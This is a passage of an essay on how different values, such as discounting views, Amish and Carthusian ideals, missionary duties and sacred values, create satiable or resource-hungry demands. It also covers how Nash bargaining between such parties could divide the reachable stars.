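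The economist Tjalling Koopmans made a more technical case in 1960 by proving that any ranking of endless streams of consumption that meets a few plausible conditions must show some impatience. One condition is that postponing two streams by the same time doesn't change which is better. Without discounting, one unit of welfare a year forever adds up to infinity, and so does the same stream with an extra unit this year, so the totals don't show the improvement. With a δ of 1%, the endless stream is worth 100 and the extra unit raises it to 101. This problem arises only if the future is endless. If 10²² stars eventually burn out, the welfare they support has a finite total, so a zero rate still allows comparisons.

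Parfit and Cowen mainly argued that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. At a δ of 1%, one death today counts as worse than a billion deaths 2,100 years from now, and it is hard to see what about those people would justify this.

One possible defence of pure time preference is partiality, since most people think they may favour their own children over strangers. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that moral philosophers broadly agree on a zero rate partly because they neglect such reasons. Parfit raised two objections to this defence in 1984. First, partiality may let us give our own children larger benefits, but it doesn't let us inflict grave harm on strangers. Second, the weight of later generations shouldn't keep shrinking towards zero, because we owe remote descendants at least what we owe any stranger.

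Because generations overlap, discounting later welfare also favours older people over younger people who are already alive, as Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the lifetime welfare of someone born 25 years after their parent counts for less than half as much as the parent's.

### What the experts recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, contacted 627 scholars who had published on social discounting and asked what rate an international organisation should use for projects with effects over more than a century. Of these, 180 gave a figure for pure time preference, ranging from zero to 8%, and 38% of the figures were no higher than 0.1%. The most common answer was zero, but Drupp and colleagues rejected the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's claim that experts broadly agree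 on a zero or near-zero rate.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues asked philosophers the same questions in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. Only 15 of the 29 who replied gave any numbers, so the philosophers' column is a rough guide.

| Pure time preference | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Median | 0.5% | 0% |
| Share answering zero | 25% | 64% |

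In the settlement model, the economists' mean rate limits demand to about 480 years of expansion, and their highest rate limits it to 67 years. The large difference is between a rate of zero and any positive rate. Some of the positive answers may not reflect pure time preference, because the most common reason respondents gave for a positive rate was the risk of extinction. One economist suggested "0.2% or so" for catastrophes.

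People's own choices look far more impatient. *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function* (2019) reports a median rate of 35% a year across 43 studies, and 43% across 16 studies that allow for present bias. In the settlement model, the solar system alone would provide about 30% of the greatest possible value at the first rate and about 44% at the second. But someone who wants a reward now instead of next year may still be willing to treat later generations as equals.

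The economist Kenneth Arrow noted, however, that rules for nuclear waste require a very small chance of a leak within 10,000 years, which implies almost no discounting. With a δ of 1%, a death that far away would have a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, too little to justify any effort to prevent it.

Ramsey seems to have held both attitudes. In a talk to a Cambridge discussion society before his 1928 paper, he said that the eventual death of the world had almost no present value at compound discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk gave Ramsey's personal discount rate and the paper gave a rate for society.

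### Rates that decline

One philosopher in the survey defended a positive rate on the Confucian ground of "differentiated love", but thought it should fall to zero over a few generations. Such a rate does not limit demand. If δ is 1% for a century and zero afterwards, every later star keeps a weight of 0.37, and the satiation point returns to 90% of all stars. A final weight of one in a billion would have almost the same effect, because 10²² stars with that weight are worth as much as 10¹³ stars today.

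A rate that declines forever without reaching zero may not limit demand either. The number of stars newly reached each year grows with t², so their total value stays finite only if the weight eventually falls faster than 1/t³. Psychologists often describe impatience with a *hyperbolic* weight such as 1/(1 + t/100), which falls much more slowly. With that weight, each year's new stars would be worth more than the last year's until there were no more galaxies to reach.

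Uncertainty about the right rate also makes the effective discount rate decline over time. If δ is equally likely to be 1% or zero, the average weight on welfare a thousand years away is about 0.5, and it never falls below 0.5 at any distance. Martin Weitzman used this kind of averaging in 1998 to argue that the far future should be discounted at the lowest possible rate. A quarter of the economists in the survey chose zero, so averaging the weights implied by all the answers gives every future star a weight of at least 0.25. Someone who trusted all of those economists equally would be as resource-hungry as a total utilitarian who never discounts, even though three-quarters of them favour a positive rate. This assumes that the answers are guesses at a single correct rate. If they instead express 180 people's different values, the economists with positive rates would still be satiable.

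Similarly, in a group, only the patient members still care much about distant dates, so their wishes dominate the combined preferences. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) constructs group preferences whose impatience declines over time in this way.

### Whether the limit lasts

Declining rates lead a civilisation to abandon its own plans. Suppose that δ is 2% for the first 50 years after the moment of choice and 0.5% after that. A civilisation can burn some fuel in 100 years to produce 100 units of welfare, or keep it another 50 years and produce 200. People today prefer to wait, because they value the later 200 units as much as 156 of the earlier ones. But once the 100 years have passed, the 2% rate applies to the extra 50 years, so the 200 units are worth only 74 and their successors burn the fuel. Ramsey saw that only a constant rate avoids this, since people in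 different centuries then make the same trade-off between any two dates. Planners who combine the wishes of people with different constant rates face the same reversals, according to work by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv cited in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024).

A constant rate still has a different problem, because each generation discounts from its own present. At 1%, today's people give welfare in the year one million a weight of about 10⁻⁴³⁴³, so they would give up almost nothing to secure every star in the universe for that date. But the people alive then will give their own welfare a weight of 1. They will want more stars, most urgently the shell they can reach in the next 230 years, which provides 90% of the discounted value of their further expansion. If stars filled space evenly, that shell would hold over four million times as many stars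 as it takes to satisfy today's people. Their successors would want the next shell, so a line of impatient generations could end up wanting the whole reachable universe without any of them becoming more patient.

The limit would last only if everyone discounted from one fixed date, such as the present year. A trust could write that rule into its charter, but later generations would have to regard their own lives as nearly worthless because they were born late, and few people would accept that. Taking later standpoints into account also lowers the discount rate. Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, show that a benevolent planner will generally give future consumption more weight than people do today.

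### Trading early stars for late ones

Forethought lists different rates of pure time preference (δ) among the reasons to trade that would remain in a technologically advanced society. Suppose two parties with linear values each own half of every star, and one has a δ of zero while the other has a δ of 1% a year. Each starts with half of its greatest possible value. The impatient party then trades its half of the stars that settlers will reach after year 840 for the patient party's half of those they reach earlier. This gives the impatient party 99% of its greatest possible value. The patient party gives up about five million stars and gains the other half of all the stars reached later.

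No other exchange between two linear views benefits both so much, unless the same resources can serve both aims. But it leaves the impatient party's heirs worse off. In the year 840 they will own about ten million stars and have no claim to any others, although they will care a great deal about the next few centuries. They never agreed to the bargain and may not feel bound by it. The patient party could leave them 1% of the later stars as a reason to keep the peace. This would mean giving up far more than the original five million stars, but still only 1% of its own future.

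The impatient side may get what it wants without trading if both sides want the same thing. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, studies people who pay separately for a shared good. In the simplest cases, the patient spend nothing early on and the less patient spend nothing later. The less patient have a "first-mover advantage", since they can spend early and leave the patient to pay for later years.

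### Patient savers

Without any bargain, patient people might slowly come to own nearly everything, because they save more. In the same model, a saver's wealth grows at (r − δ)/η a year. If η is 1.26, the wealth of a saver with a δ of zero therefore grows about 0.8 percentage points a year faster than that of a saver with a δ of 1%, whatever the return on investment. A patient saver who starts with a millionth of the other's wealth catches up after about 1,700 years. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concludes that on standard assumptions patient donors should invest most of their money in most circumstances.

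Ramsey conjectured that in the long run the most patient people would own all the capital. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) finds that an economy can settle into that state, but that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital lets less patient people keep a share. Inheritance can also stop the most patient from owning everything. *Heterogeneous Time-Preference and the Distribution of Wealth* models an economy in which some people die in each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random, so a patient saver's fortune may pass to an heir who spends it. Even a 10% chance of losing the fortune each century would leave it only about a one-in-six chance of lasting 1,700 years.

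Patient savers may also have too little time to build up a large share. If people divide up the galaxies within a century, a patient saver's wealth will only have doubled or so relative to an impatient one's, so a share of one millionth will have become about two millionths. Forethought makes this point about early decisions that later people can't undo, and suggests that trade could transfer control to patient views much faster than saving. It also warns that people may be patient in pursuit of almost anything, including their own interests or a misguided ideology.

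## Religious and traditional ideals, communal and universal

Religious communities have pursued the same aims for centuries. Some of these aims are communal, tied to a particular place, people and way of life, and their followers don't expect outsiders to join. Others are universal and carry a message for everyone. This distinction doesn't determine whether an ideal is satiable or resource-hungry. A small community's needs can grow without limit if its members have many children, while a duty to preach to everyone may need only one planet's resources.

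### Land for the next generation

The Old Order Amish are Christians of German descent who live mainly in the rural United States. Each congregation has its own *Ordnung*, a set of mostly unwritten rules. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, these rules forbid members to own cars, televisions or computers, or to take electricity from public power lines. The Amish believe that happiness requires limits and that people without them become arrogant and self-destructive. According to *You hold the whole world in your hand*, the churches' main worry about technology is that it makes individuals self-reliant.

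There are about 40 Amish affiliations, and Michigan Public (2013) reported that they often disagree about whether a device would strengthen the community or tear it apart. Amish in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, accept electricity but don't connect to the grid.

Someone who lives by such rules has a prudential curve that flattens early. Extra wealth might even do harm, but the community can refuse it, just as a civilisation can leave a star unused.

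It is harder to have enough land. *The Cultivation of the Soil as a Moral Directive* (Ericksen, Ericksen and Hostetler, 1980) describes the ideal Lancaster family as working a farm of under fifty acres. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the Amish population of North America at 421,200, and data the demographer Cory Anderson discussed in a Penn State interview give about 5.3 people per household. Fifty acres for every household would therefore take about 4 million acres, a sixth of Indiana. But the population doubles about every 20 years. At that rate, the Amish would need about 4 billion acres after two centuries, roughly all the world's cropland. Their need for land is threshold-shaped at any one time, but the threshold doubles whenever the population does.

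The 20-year doubling time is a rough figure. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, complained that people often quote doubling times without giving a source, and that some estimates use the number of congregations as a proxy for population. Elizabethtown College's population estimates since 2017 imply a doubling time of 22 years. The latest year's growth implies 28 years for the population but only 13 for the number of congregations. Even at 28 years, ten doublings take less than three centuries.

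Nearly all of the Amish population's growth comes from births. Anderson found that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that about 85% of people born Amish remain Amish. The population would stop growing only if that share fell to about a third. He found only 154 outsiders who had joined over 70 or 80 years. The Amish accept outsiders who follow the rules but do not seek converts, according to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* describes a study of 37,000 households in which the very strict Swartzentruber Amish had the most children. They may therefore need the most new farms, even though they probably want the least for themselves.

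Whether the Amish are satiable depends on what their ideal requires. They need no more land than they have if it is enough that their way of life survives, but no fixed amount will do if every child should be able to farm. Ericksen and colleagues looked for signs that scarce land was changing Amish behaviour. They found no fall in the number of children, although other farming communities had responded to land shortages by having smaller families. About half of Lancaster's Amish men did not farm, though some had retired or were saving for a farm. The share who left the Amish rose from 18% of those born in the 1910s to 24% of those born in the 1930s, perhaps because of the price of land. But it was 28% among those born before 1850, when land was easy to get, so other things matter too.

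Families can also move to new settlements. The Amish founded 43 in North America in the past year, for reasons that include cheaper farmland, isolation and a way out of church disputes. Other planets could in principle serve the same purposes, although the Amish would presumably need others to transport them, since their rules restrict technology, including car ownership.

### Thirteen monks

The Carthusians, a Catholic order of hermits, limited their numbers. According to English Heritage, the order began in 1084, when Bruno and his companions settled at the Grande Chartreuse, in a rocky and desolate part of the diocese of Grenoble. Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century abbot, wrote that they restricted their land and cattle and fixed their number at thirteen monks, eighteen lay brothers and a few servants (Catholic Answers, *Carthusian Order*). The order's early rules, translated in Ginex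 (2018), *The Consuetudines of Guigo I, 5th Prior of the Carthusian Order*, include a chapter explaining why the number is so small.

Carthusian monks have no children, so the needs of one house stay the same. The order could still grow by adding houses, and by 1117 eight other communities were following the same practices. Yet Bruno had not intended to found an order. The Carthusian Order's Statutes describe the aim of monastic life as "the perfection of love". More cattle would not bring the monks closer to that aim, and it gives them no reason to want as many houses as possible.

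A community that doesn't seek converts can also shrink. India's Parsis, Zoroastrians whose ancestors came from Iran, have traditionally not accepted converts, and their number roughly halved between 1941 and 2011. Parsis disagree about whether the children of women who marry outsiders belong. Even vast resources would not supply the people the community lacks.

Even the Amish have disagreed about whether to look beyond their own communities. In the 1950s, a mission movement set out to renew Amish churches and evangelise the rest of society, and Nolt (2001) writes that it divided communities and gave rise to new congregations. *Realignment and Division in the Amish Community of Allen County, Indiana* (2013) traces a 2005 split partly to the same tension between evangelical theology and the Old Order outlook.

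### One more soul

The evangelical side of these disputes could appeal to the *Great Commission*, in which Jesus tells his disciples to make disciples of all nations (Matthew 28:19). Muslims have a comparable practice, *da'wa*, or inviting people to Islam. In the Qur'an, God tells Muhammad to invite people "with wisdom" and to argue with them in the best way (16:125).

Christianity and Islam both have sayings about the worth of a single convert. In Luke 15:7, Jesus says there is more joy in heaven over one sinner who repents than over ninety-nine righteous people. In a well-known hadith, Muhammad says that guiding one person to Islam is better than owning the finest camels. If every soul matters equally, the value of a mission grows in proportion to the number of people it saves.

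This makes value linear in souls, but not necessarily in stars. If the mission concerns only people who will exist anyway, its value rises linearly until everyone is saved and then stays flat, and eight billion people fit on one planet. Value keeps rising with each additional star only if it is also good to create more people so that they can be saved. In Genesis 1:28, God tells humans to be fruitful and fill the earth, but the verse does not mention galaxies.

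Belief in hell could make the line slope downwards. If a lost soul is as bad as a saved one is good, adding people makes things better only if more than half of them are saved. The philosopher Kenneth Himma has argued that people who believe in eternal damnation for everyone outside their faith have a strong moral reason not to have children.

No value function can represent a view on which salvation is infinitely good, just as none could represent Crisp's absolute priority for people below the threshold. A missionary could avoid this problem by counting only souls saved and using everything else to break ties.

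Some Christians deny that missions change how many people are saved. The Westminster Confession, a Calvinist statement of faith from the 1640s, holds that God has fixed the number, so nobody can increase or reduce it. Calvinists still preach, because they believe God commands it and may use preaching to bring the chosen to faith. Methodists hold that anyone may accept or refuse God's grace. The Qur'an tells Muhammad that he cannot guide everyone he loves, because God guides whom he wills (28:56).

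### All nations

According to Matthew 24:14, people will preach the gospel in the whole world as a testimony to all nations, and then the end will come. This reads as a harsh threshold, since the end does not come until the last nation has heard. It also requires much less than saving everyone, because people can hear the message and reject it.

Christians disagree about the threshold for fulfilling the prophecy in Matthew 24:14. If "nations" means countries, there are about 200. Many evangelical agencies instead count peoples with their own language and culture, of which there are thousands, and often treat a people as reached once about 2% of its members are evangelical. Some Christians think the prophecy came true in the first century, since Colossians 1:23 describes the gospel as already proclaimed to every creature under heaven. They take "the end" to mean the destruction of the Temple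 in Jerusalem in 70 CE. The Greek word for "world" in the verse means the inhabited world, so other galaxies don't count unless somebody lives there.

Many Muslim jurists give da'wa a different kind of threshold by treating it as a collective duty. If enough people carry it out, nobody else is at fault for not doing so. The main verse calls for a community "among you" that invites people to what is good (Qur'an 3:104). Commentators have long disputed whether this singles out a group, such as scholars, or addresses all Muslims.

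An ideal fulfilled only when everyone accepts it would be convex, and its followers should favour the all-or-nothing lotteries described earlier. Philippians 2:10–11 describes a future in which every knee bows and every tongue confesses. If 7,000 peoples each had an independent 99% chance of accepting the faith, the chance that all of them would accept it would be less than one in 10³⁰. Spreading across the stars would create more peoples and make unanimity even less likely. So this ideal is convex in the share of people who believe, but it gives its followers no reason to want more stars and may give them a reason to keep humanity small and close together.

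| Ideal | What counts | Returns to resources |
|---|---|---|
| One Carthusian house | A few dozen people living by the rule | Threshold-shaped, far below one star |
| A farm for every Amish child | Families with land | Threshold-shaped, but the threshold doubles with the population |
| Saving people who will exist anyway | Souls saved | Linear until everyone is saved, then flat |
| Creating people who will be saved | Souls saved | Linear to the last star |
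| Preaching to every people | Whether the last one has heard | A jump, perhaps with one planet |
| Universal acceptance | Whether everyone believes | Flat in stars, convex in the share of believers |

Few believers aim to achieve universal acceptance of their faith through their own efforts. Many Christians expect it only when God ends history. The Qur'an says that God could have made everyone on earth believe, and asks Muhammad whether he would compel people to do so (10:99). Another verse says that God could have made humanity one community but chose to test people, who should therefore compete in good deeds (5:48). Some Muslims take this to mean that God wants religious variety to last, while others think it only explains why variety exists.

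### Whether a duty has returns

Drawing any of these curves assumes that believers want to maximize something. Scripture often seems to conflict with that idea. In Psalm 50, God says he owns the cattle on a thousand hills and would not ask people for food if he were hungry. The prophet Micah asks whether thousands of rams would please God, and answers that God wants justice, mercy and humility (6:7–8). In Mark 12, a poor widow puts two small coins into the Temple treasury, and Jesus says she has given more than the rich, because they gave from their surplus and she gave all she had. If the worth of a gift depends on the share of their wealth that people give, making everyone a billion times richer would not make their gifts worth more.

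Duties also differ from goods in that they concern a person's own actions. Imagine an Amish man who could persuade five relatives to give up their cars, but only by driving to see them. If having fewer Amish drivers were a good to maximise, he should drive. If he refuses, he is treating the rule as a limit on his own actions, however many others drive. A value function can still represent his refusal if it counts his own disobedience as especially bad, but then two men with the same faith need different functions, because each gives special weight to his own.

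The curves are misleading as explanations of why someone prays or obeys, but they are more useful for describing what a community would ask for, such as farmland, quiet, its own schools or freedom to preach. Even satiable demands can have high stakes, since a monk who needs only a cell and a garden may lose everything he cares about if someone takes them away.

### What people refuse to sell

The curves also assume that enough of one thing can make up for the loss of another. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a *sacred value* as one that a moral community treats as infinitely or transcendentally important, which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. Sacred values need not be religious. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock give the example of asking people what their children are worth in money, which people find both offensive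 and confusing.

In one experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 228 people to judge a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to save a five-year-old boy, Johnny. Some read that his liver transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and salaries. This is a *taboo trade-off*, between a sacred value and an ordinary one. Others read that the only available liver could save either Johnny or another boy, which is a *tragic trade-off* between two sacred values. The descriptions also varied in what the administrator chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

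On an outrage scale from 1 to 7, choosing the hospital's other needs over Johnny scored 5.41, and saving him scored 2.45. But an administrator who saved Johnny after long thought scored 3.43, against 1.51 for one who did so at once, so merely considering the money counted against him. When the choice was between two boys, long thought reduced the outrage from 4.37 to 3.18.

Communities differ in what they hold sacred. In another experiment, student activists judged trades such as buying votes, organs and the right to adopt a child. The trades angered socialists, liberals and conservatives but hardly bothered libertarians.

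Real disputes are a harder test. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They first identified people who would reject a compromise however much it benefited their own side. Of the settlers, 46% said that Jews must never give up part of the Land of Israel. Of the students, 54% took a similar position on both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and about 80% of the refugees did so on the right of return.

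Each participant then judged one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. One set for the settlers was:

| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Compromise alone | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states |
| With money | The United States also gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| With a symbolic concession | Palestinians also give up any claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |

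Adding a benefit made the deal more acceptable to people who merely had strong preferences against it, but it made those with sacred values angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. They also reacted this way in versions where the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Among students with sacred values, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half when Israel made a symbolic concession. Among settlers with sacred values, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three-quarters when Palestinians made one. Ginges and colleagues designed these concessions to bring no material gain, and people didn't think they made the deals more likely to work.

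These results are hard to fit with any curve. If settlers gave the land infinite weight, an extra billion dollars should have made no difference to them, but it made the deal worse. The most likely explanation is that people objected to the offer itself, because it implied that the land had a price. A value function could include the insult, but then the value of a settlement would depend on more than who gets which resources.

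The deals were hypothetical, and Tetlock and colleagues caution that people's real choices may not match their declarations, so the answers may exaggerate how firmly people would refuse. In a summary of his own research, reproduced by Library of Social Science (2018), Atran reports that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

Sacred values can also give way. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) found that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. Religious authorities can also change the rule itself. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy until pressure from the US government grew intense. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

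### One hill and two claims

The site in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif covers about a billionth of the Earth's land. If only one group wanted it, that group's demand would be among the easiest to meet. Even a total utilitarian who wanted every star could leave the solar system alone and lose almost nothing.

If two groups each insist on sole control of the same holy site, however, at most one can succeed, no matter what else they are offered. Someone who wants a hundred million galaxies for their matter can accept any hundred million, so a rival with a claim to one of them can keep it. But there is only one Temple Mount, and offering a galaxy in exchange for it may cause the kind of outrage that Ginges and colleagues measured.

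Having similar values doesn't help in such cases. Worshippers of two different deities may have nothing to pool. Forethought adds that either would probably gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than with the other, although the two worshippers have more in common.

Sometimes people can share a holy place by separating prayer from control. At the shrine in Hebron that Jews call the Cave of the Patriarchs and Muslims call the Ibrahimi Mosque, each community has its own area and has the whole building to itself on ten days a year. Israeli soldiers guard the arrangement. It can work for people who mainly want to pray, but not for those who think the other side's prayers defile the place.

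Indigenous peoples' ties to land can be just as specific. In 1980, the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million to the Sioux for the government's seizure of the Black Hills in South Dakota. The tribes refused the money because taking it would have meant accepting the loss of hills they hold sacred. With interest, the fund has since passed $1 billion. Some members disagreed with the refusal and sued to have the money paid out.

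A bill in the 1980s would have returned federal land in the Black Hills to the Sioux and let private owners keep theirs, but Congress never passed it. In 1970, Congress had returned Blue Lake in New Mexico, with about 48,000 acres around it, to the people of Taos Pueblo, who, like the Sioux, refused money for their sacred land. The Blue Lake land had been part of a national forest, so its return evicted nobody.

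## Which combinations of values leave room for a bargain

Congress could return Blue Lake because the land mattered far more to Taos Pueblo than to anyone who had to give it up. Differences like that make *moral trade* possible, an exchange that improves things according to each side's moral view. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling, Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. Whether people could make such trades over the stars depends largely on the shapes of their returns to resources and on what each side gets if they fail to agree.

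### The efficient edge and the fallback

Suppose two parties are negotiating over resources. Each possible agreement is a point on a chart, with its value to one party along the bottom and its value to the other up the side. The *efficient edge* consists of the points from which neither party can gain unless the other loses. The *fallback* is the point where they end up if talks fail. They have room for a bargain if some of the edge lies above and to the right of the fallback.

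Tomasik applies this to the deep ecologists and animal welfarists from earlier, who disagree about whether to keep wild habitats. He imagines the two groups racing to control the first machine powerful enough to decide the future. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 50 to each on average.

But the ecologists may mind losing lions far more than termites, and some may accept lifelike robots in place of suffering animals. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least. If the ecologists find this about 60% as good as victory, both sides get about 60% of the value of victory for certain, instead of 50% on average. Not every ecologist would accept the robots. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that he was glad to have predators in his woods, even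 unseen, and would be less satisfied with "robot beasties".

Both sides gain from a bargain because both have diminishing returns to control. Each can secure what it cares about most and give up what it cares about least, so the Pareto frontier bulges outwards. Tomasik models this frontier as E = 100 − A²/100, where E is the value to the ecologists and A is the value to the welfarists.

Both sides would prefer many points on that edge to fighting. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties should choose the point that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. He proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the result must be on the efficient edge, parties in identical positions must do equally well, the units in which a party measures value must not matter, and removing options the parties would not have chosen must not change the result.

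On Tomasik's curve, with even odds of winning, the Nash bargain gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, the fallback would be 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists, and the bargain would give them about 33 and 89. Both sides still gain, but the stronger side gets more of what it wants, which Tomasik dislikes but sees no way to avoid.

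Opponents may also fight because they disagree about their chances of winning. Two equally overconfident sides can agree on a point on Tomasik's curve only if each puts its chance below about 62%, since no point gives both sides more than that.

### A linear party and a satiable party

A bargain between a linear party and a satiable one can be much better for both. Suppose they divide all reachable resources and neither gets anything if talks fail. Let y be the satiable party's share. The division is worth 1 − y to the linear party and y/(y + k) to the satiable one, where k is the share that takes the satiable party halfway to its ceiling. The Nash bargain maximises

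(1 − y) × y/(y + k).

Setting the derivative to zero gives y² + 2ky − k = 0, so

y = √(k² + k) − k,

which is about √k when k is small. Measured against what it would get from owning everything, each party ends up with the same fraction, 1 − y.

| k | Satiable party's share of resources | What each gets, as a share of its ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 59% |
| 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 99% |
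| 10⁻²² (one star) | 10⁻¹¹ | Almost all |

In the last row, the satiable party gets 10¹¹ stars, about a Milky Way's worth, though it needed only nine stars to reach its satiation point. Forethought describes almost the same arrangement, in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and total utilitarians take every other galaxy.

The satiable party needs very little power to get such a deal. If the fallback is a fight for everything, which the satiable party has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, the Nash bargain still gives it about 100 million stars and leaves it only a hundred-millionth short of its ideal. Overconfidence is also less of an obstacle than on Tomasik's curve. Even if both sides were 99.999% sure of winning, both would do better by agreeing.

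### The other pairs

The table below compares two fallbacks: a fight at even odds, in which the winner takes everything and nothing is destroyed, and a peaceful even split. For the satiable party, k is one star. The convex party values a share x of the resources at x². Each cell lists the parties' values in the same order as the first column.

| Pair | Fight | Even split | Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
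| Satiable, satiable | 0.5, 0.5 | Almost 1 each | Almost 1 each |
| Satiable, linear | 0.5, 0.5 | Almost 1, 0.5 | Almost 1 each |
| Satiable, convex | 0.5, 0.5 | Almost 1, 0.25 | Almost 1 each |
| Linear, linear | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Linear, convex | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 instead of a fight; 0.625, 0.375 instead of a split |
| Convex, convex | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |

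Two satiable parties only need to avoid fighting. They could still clash over a particular place, such as a site both hold sacred. They might also care about what happens outside their own shares. For someone who counts goods and bads separately, one bad star in another party's territory could halve the value of the future.

A convex party can easily bargain with a satiable one, because the satiable party wants so little that the convex party loses almost nothing by conceding it. The exception is a convex party whose aim fails unless it has every star. Two convex parties do best with a lottery, as described earlier.

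A linear party can also offer a gamble to a convex one, since the linear party cares only about its average share. If they start from an even split, the convex party can swap its half for a 37.5% chance of everything. This leaves the linear party with a 62.5% chance, and each gains 0.125. If they would otherwise fight, they already face a gamble for everything, so a bargain helps only by preventing destruction.

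### Two linear parties

When two parties with linear returns want incompatible things, the Pareto frontier is a straight line. Tomasik imagines one side that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If the paperclip side has twice as much power, each side values a two-to-one split of all resources exactly as much as a fight at two-to-one odds.

The parties can do better if the same resources serve both aims, which Forethought calls a *hybrid good*. Tomasik imagines a staple with room for paperclips inside. Suppose each unit of resources spent on these staples also produces half as much value for the paperclip side as a unit spent on paperclips. The staple side has no reason of its own to use this design, but it can offer to do so in return for more resources. The Nash bargain then gives the staple side half of the resources instead of a third, and the paperclip side's value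 rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

A hybrid good can at most double the value that two parties with equal shares get, because each can reach half of the best possible value alone. The good must achieve more than half of the best possible value on both views, or at least one party would rather keep its own share. This is hard if a few uses of resources are vastly better than the rest and each party has a different favourite. The maximum gain rises with the number of parties, but Forethought doubts that any one good could be nearly optimal for a hundred different sets of values.

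Linear parties can also gain if they value different places or materials. Suppose one side gets 90% of its value from planets and 10% from stars, and the other the reverse. If they split everything evenly, each gets 50% of the value it would get from owning everything. If each takes the resource it values more, both get 90%. Similar trades are possible between people who care about our solar system and people indifferent to location, or between patient and impatient people.

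Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, object that the argument about linear parties wrongly treats the total as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion while another works on turning matter into computers, and both would end up with more usable resources. Getting these technologies sooner matters because the expansion of space carries more galaxies out of reach every year. They are right that linear parties can gain from working together, but the size of the gain depends on what each could have invented alone. If both would soon have had the same technology anyway, cooperation saves only the resources that would have moved out of reach in the meantime.

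### Expansion without suffering

Suffering-focused people and expansionists can gain from a bargain because they care about different features of the same stars. Tomasik compares programs that suffer to pollution. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people harmed by a factory could bargain with its owner. Suffering-focused people could likewise give others stars that they might otherwise have controlled, in exchange for those others using painless programs.

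Suppose that using painless programs reduces the value expansionists get from a star by 2%, and that suffering-focused people control 5% of the stars and would leave them empty. Without a deal, expansionists fill the other 95% with programs that suffer, and get 95% of the maximum possible value. If the suffering-focused side hands over its stars in exchange for painless programs everywhere, the expansionists get 98% and nobody suffers. If the suffering-focused side controlled only 1% of the stars, it could trade them for painless programs in at most half of the universe.

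The deal works because the expansionists want what the programs produce and don't care whether the programs suffer. If someone wants the suffering itself, for instance to punish wrongdoers, there is no painless substitute to offer them.

### Goods that everyone values a little

A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Forethought credits Milton Friedman with first noticing the pattern, and says that trades over such goods could benefit linear parties far more than hybrid goods do.

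In its main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", a made-up name for something everyone values, perhaps civilisations of flourishing people. Each owner values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium, and simulations of other people hardly at all. If they act separately, they all make simulations of themselves, and each gets 1 unit of value. If they all make consensium, each gets a thousandth of a unit from each of a million galaxies, or 1,000 units.

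The same reasoning applies to the earlier example in which 10 billion people divide $100 trillion between basics, copies of themselves and a shared good.

| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

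If everyone contributes together, each dollar that one person gives up brings $10 billion to the shared good. This is worth 0.05 units to that person, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies. People therefore spend only $100 on basics instead of $400, and each person's total value rises from 260 to 505. If fewer than 5 billion people took part, the shared good would get nothing, because each participant would gain more by spending the money on copies.

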